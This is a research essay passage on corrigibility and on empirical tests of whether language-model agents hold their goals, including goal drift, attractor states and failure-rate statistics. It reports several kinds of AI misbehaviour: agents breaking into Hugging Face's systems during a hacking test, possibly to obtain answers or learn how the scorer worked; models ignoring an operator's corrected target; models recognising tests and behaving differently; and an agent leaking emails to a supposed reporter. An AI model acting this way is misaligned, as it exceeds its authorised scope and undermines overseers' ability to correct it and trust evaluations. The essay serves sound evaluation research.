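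The engineers improve the design, so the probe only has to leave the channel open, even though it doesn't have being reprogrammable as a goal. This is a weaker requirement than Christiano's. Harms similarly argues that a system which doesn't protect itself will let its makers improve it. A system that follows instructions only when people ask politely is well inside such a basin, because people can politely ask it to follow all instructions. The system with an exception for the overseer's friend is outside the basin, because it accepts every message except the one that would remove the exception.

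In *On corrigibility and its basin*, Hobson (2022) defines the basin as all the designs that human programmers could make fully corrigible by actively working on them. A system that shuts down whenever it sees a picture of a banana is in the basin, since the programmers can ask about glitches and then order this one removed. Systems that handle contradictory instructions differently, such as by obeying the more senior person or tossing a coin, are also in the basin because one is easy to change into another.

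On this definition, the size of the basin depends on the skill of whoever is steering. Hobson notes that an empty programming window would be in the basin of somebody brilliant enough to write a corrigible AI from scratch, but not in his own if he had only a week. The basin can therefore shrink while a system's attitude to correction stays the same. If successors become harder for people to understand, their overseers will notice fewer errors and make worse repairs, and r will rise. Christiano and the critics disagree about whether the system's own help makes up for this.

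### Whether the overseers' values have a basin too

So far, error has meant the gap between the system's target and what its overseers want. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asks whether what the overseers want might also be wrong. People may give too much weight to the ideology of their time, avoid arguments against their own moral beliefs, or be careless with the new experiences and powerful persuasion that AI makes possible. The overseer and the corrigible system then together form an agent with distorted values, and Christiano's argument includes no way to correct them.

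Dai argues that corrigibility has a problem whether or not human values have a broad basin of attraction of their own. If they do, people who start with mistaken values will eventually correct them. But a system that learned human values directly, and slightly wrong, might then correct itself too, so corrigibility would lose much of its claimed advantage. If they don't, a perfectly corrigible system may faithfully carry out its overseers' mistakes.

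One reply under the post suggests that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. If people built it carefully, a system that looked for errors in its own moral reasoning, using its best current idea of what an error is, might remove mistakes faster than it made new ones. Dai doubts that people will be that careful. In 2022 he estimated that the equivalent of three people were working full time on the relevant questions, and he called that estimate generous. Another reply is that corrigibility at least avoids locking in today's preferences. Dai answers that overseers who don't want to reconsider their views could lock them in anyway. He adds that a system that had learned people's values might make this problem easier to see, because researchers could inspect what it had learned about how people change their minds.

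The process may also have several resting points. A corrigible system helps to build the society in which the next generation of overseers grows up, and those overseers then correct the system. Each step could seem reasonable to the people alive at the time, yet the process might end in a world that people today would find appalling, such as one where everyone spends their life having their brain's pleasure centre stimulated. In the toy model, the error relative to the overseers' wishes would stay close to zero throughout, because those wishes would change along with the system.

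### What evidence would decide

Researchers could estimate r directly by planting a known flaw. They could train a model to make a hidden exception to its instructions, have it help prepare the next model's training, and test whether the exception weakens over several generations. If Christiano's argument is right, it should, provided that the model's goals otherwise match its overseers' goals. Repeating the test with flaws of different kinds and sizes would show where the basin ends. A misaligned model can pass on its misalignment through filtered lists of numbers, so errors can get past a check of the data. That finding doesn't test Christiano's claim, though, because nobody had asked the model to improve its successor.

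Researchers could test the misleading-gloss argument by having one team repair a planted flaw using only some of the situations in which it appears. A second team would then try the model in very different situations that the first had never seen. If the repairs carried over, engineers would have reason to expect their fixes to reach some hidden errors too. To test the objection about many directions, researchers could compare how often models recover from random changes to their networks with how often they recover from the changes that training actually makes. If models recovered far more often from the changes made by training, even when several came at once, that would support the reply that likely changes lie in few directions.

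These tests would be more informative if they went badly. If planted flaws persisted or grew in current models, there would be little reason to expect them to shrink in more capable ones. If the flaws shrank, that would be weaker evidence about more capable models, because the models tested wouldn't yet have redesigned themselves or had much reason to hide anything from the testers.

Dai's question is harder to test, because nobody can measure how far a person's values are from the ones they ought to have. Researchers could check whether groups with very different moral views move closer together when they have time, good information and no pressure to agree. Persistent disagreement would suggest that values can settle in more than one place, but agreement might only mean that the groups had come to share a mistake.

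## Testing whether language-model agents hold their target

Nobody can yet prove that an assistant built on a language model converges, but testers can run it, disturb it and count what happens. Flint's procedure for optimising systems carries over, with an added check on what the agent is able to do:

1. State the target, and what would count as leaving it, before the first run.
2. Choose the disturbances, such as obstacles, competing instructions, long histories or changed surroundings.
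3. Run the agent many times with and without each disturbance, and record how often it reaches or returns to the target.
4. Test separately whether the agent can do each thing the task requires.
5. Compare its results with what those abilities would allow.

The last two steps matter because an agent that can't do a task may get the same result as one that hardly tries. MEG for a known goal doesn't distinguish them, since it depends only on how well the agent does.

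### Ability and effort

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave eight models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was typically off by about 10 per cent, so averaging four readings would halve the error.

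The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of that size to the heights in the tower task and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. This gave the result the model would get if it measured as carefully there as it did when measuring was its only job. The score is

```
goal-directedness  =        actual result − random result
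                       ----------------------------------------
                       result its abilities allow − random result
```

Two blocks picked at random have a combined height of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

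Most models scored below 1 on this task, mainly because they took too few readings. Every model measured each block fewer times when the heights were part of a larger task, and the larger tasks' greater length didn't explain the drop. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading of each of five blocks, including 11.32 cm for a block that could not be taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so and built a poor tower.

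Another task was to build two towers of nearly equal height while the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built as well as they did when they only had to build. GPT-4o scored lower because it built almost perfectly when given a design to follow but did no better than the others on the full task.

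The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues point out that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its output short may be pursuing brevity effectively while neglecting the blocks. The researchers excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, which may have removed some of the worst failures to pursue the goal. They also excluded reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. The tests took place in March and April 2025, and some of the models were already older versions, such as GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024.

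### Errors that fit a wrong map

An agent can also miss its target because it is wrong about its surroundings, as Levine's pizza drone did. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for such errors in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model moved through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid written out in its prompt.

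Rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But it also picked up a key in 17 per cent of runs where there was no door. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

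They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activations. The probes reconstructed a map of the grid that was right for about 70 per cent of squares. It showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, but little detail about walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this reconstructed map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

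We should compare that 58 per cent with what chance would produce. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so even a map with a random goal would make about half of all errors look sensible. In a maze with one best move per square, the share would be about a quarter. The measured figures were 88 per cent in nearly open grids and 37 per cent in the densest mazes, so the evidence is much weaker for mazes. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

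A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests based on interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise them. In the grid study, editing the activations in a single layer didn't change the model's moves. Edits had an effect only when made in all layers at once, so it remains unclear whether the reconstructed map guides the model.

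### Drift over long tasks

An agent may pursue its target at first and abandon it later, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, told a model either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and messages during the run pushed it towards the other goal. All the models drifted under this pressure, but they drifted less when the system prompt told them to ignore competing goals.

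In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model had invested all its money, they measured drift as the share in the wrong kind of stock. They also tested whether a model would recover if it took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted.

| Situation | Held or returned to the target consistently |
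|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure from a fresh start | every model except GPT-4o-mini |
| Takeover after GPT-4o-mini had drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Takeover after GPT-4o-mini had missed a planned change of goal, in the longer version | GPT-5.1 only |

A model's state includes its whole history, because its next action depends on that history. The first row therefore tests one kind of starting state, and the other two test whether the basin also includes states in which somebody has already bought the wrong stocks. Most of the models did not recover from those states within the ten steps they had. This matters because agents often take over work from other agents.

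Some of this drift may come from a misunderstanding. Several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the prompt specified that the budget included existing holdings.

Holding a target firmly isn't always good. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt's target from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude switched well when it reasoned before acting. An operator who edits the prompt to correct a target would want the model to switch, so a test of drift needs to be paired with a test of whether the model follows corrections. A related problem arises in a simulated emergency room, where models were told to put insured patients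 first and counted as drifting if they treated the sickest first instead. Most models recovered better there than in the trading simulation, so results from one environment don't transfer reliably to another.

How much an agent drifts also depends on the direction of the pressure. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents on a series of programming tasks with a constraint to follow throughout. It reports strong evidence that agents are more likely to break a constraint that conflicts with their values than one that fits them. It names three likely factors in drift: how well the constraint fits the model's values, pressure against the constraint, and the context that builds up during the work. A tester who only pushes an agent towards something its training discourages will therefore underestimate drift.

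### An end state nobody chose

The experiments above had a target that somebody had named. Anthropic also let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with no task, and the conversations converged on a state that nobody had chosen. Anthropic described this in the model's system card, a report on its testing published in May 2025.

In 90 to 100 per cent of the interactions described in the card, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it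 had emerged without intentional training for it.

Conversations with other starting points reached this state less often. In automated tests that gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, about 13 per cent of interactions reached it within 50 turns. When the two copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not yet turned to spiritual themes. This is some evidence that Claude wasn't pursuing the later state, since a system pursuing it would have had reason to keep talking. Claude did describe the state as joyous when researchers showed it the transcripts, but it might say the same of many states that its conversations never reach.

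The leading explanation is a feedback loop. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish found it plausible that training gives the model a slight tendency towards warmth and curiosity, which each copy reflects back a little more strongly. The interviewer objected that such a loop should make the conversations ever more excited, whereas they eventually become calm and almost silent. Fish agreed that simple amplification doesn't predict these shifts, and was surprised that one theme dominated so consistently. Both researchers also said that a suitable prompt can steer the conversation elsewhere.

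Later work found the same state in models other than Claude. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual phases in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the dynamics of dialogue produce the state, rather than the characteristics of a particular model. But the three exceptions had the same kind of dialogue, so the model must matter too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which phase each conversation had reached, and the classifications may depend on the choice of judge.

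Conversations may have other end states when the models have a topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial questions. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then removed the effect of the topic. Debates between two copies of a model tended to end in a region of this numerical space characteristic of that model. The pattern was similar when the models had neutral roles, and repeated runs returned to similar regions. When different models debated, their replies tended to shift towards Claude Haiku's style if it was one of the pair, while GPT-4.1 nano's replies shifted easily towards its partner's style.

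The repeated runs are better evidence than one of Ko and Geiping's statistics, which divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance already includes the spread of both models' endpoints, so the value can't fall below 1. Two models with identical distributions of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

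A stronger test would interrupt a conversation after it had settled, for instance with a question about tax, and check whether it returned to the same state. If it did so after many different interruptions, that state would be an attractor in the strict sense. If it carried on about tax, the state would only be where undisturbed conversations tend to end.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

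An agent's target can be unclear even when its actions are dramatic and well documented. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Levine, hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent supplied it.

The agents may have broken in to steal the answers to the test, or to find out how its scorer worked. Their actions alone could hardly settle which, because either motive would explain the break-in. The investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned in writing about how to carry out the attack.

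One agent can also have several motives. It might join the attack because another agent proposed it, and also because it hopes to learn about the scorer in order to score well. Hundreds of agents may also have different motives from one another. Their written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out what drove a choice, and Levine notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

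Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests two further tests in a sealed simulation. Researchers could first give the agents a full description of the scorer and see whether they still attacked. Stopping would suggest that they had wanted to understand the scorer, since agents that wanted the answers would still have a reason to attack. Researchers could then make the score independent of anything the agents could learn about the scorer. If the agents learned of the change and still investigated the scorer, they would seem to value the knowledge for some reason other than the score.

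Testers don't always have to identify a model's motive. For example, a developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know whether it reliably stays within its authorised scope. If the limits of that scope are clear, testers can write them down beforehand and check the records for violations.

### How much a clean result proves

If an agent stays within its limits in all of 300 independent trials, we can rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 0.05, and it would be smaller still at higher rates. For large numbers of trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

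| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would pass all 300 trials about 97 per cent of the time. Over a million similar tasks, it would fail about 100 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are, and choosing a bad stock is usually less serious than attacking another company's computers.

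The trials also have to be independent. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment with 10 random seeds, and each run under pressure had 30 steps. The resulting 300 steps can't count as 300 trials, because each decision depends on earlier ones in the same run. If a run counts as a failure when the model abandons its goal, ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The emergency-room experiments used five seeds, so five clean runs there would be compatible with a rate of up to 45 per cent.

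Running more trials doesn't reveal failures caused by disturbances that the trials leave out. The newer trading models would probably have passed many more runs from a fresh start, yet several failed when they inherited another model's history. Tests can miss goal misgeneralisation in the same way, since an agent that runs to the end of the level passes every test in which the coin is there. The percentage in the table applies to new situations only if they come from the same mixture as the trials. Someone trying to make the agent fail will choose situations outside that mixture, so testers also need people who search for failures, though a search that finds none doesn't yield a percentage.

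### When the model recognises the test

The calculation assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only about 30 of the 300 trials are then evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and its failure rate in that situation could be as high as about 10 per cent. If it recognises every test, 300 clean trials put no limit on that rate. Testers usually don't know what share of the tests the model recognised, so they can't correct the figure.

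Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better, so the test may overstate or understate the failure rate. In *Claude Finds God*, Bowman describes a test in which Claude was managing an inbox where every email described terrible wrongdoing. Claude gathered the evidence and sent it to an obviously made-up address for an investigative reporter. Bowman took this as a sign that the model was playing along with a story, since it could tell that this was no way to reach a journalist. Menon and colleagues found that some models wrote that they might be in a test, and suggest that this could have led those models to follow the user's latest instruction instead of the operator's.

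Testers can't rule out that a model recognised a test just by removing the trials in which it voices suspicion. Bowman doesn't regard such remarks as a strong indicator, because a model can play along without saying so and, very rarely, a model says the same thing in real use. Testers could compare a scenario with a more realistic version of it. Recognition is one possible cause of a change in the failure rate, but the rate could also stay the same because the model recognised both versions as tests. Bowman and Fish also want evidence from real use, where there is no test to recognise. But ordinary use contains few of the rare situations that testers most want to know about, and failures in it do real harm.
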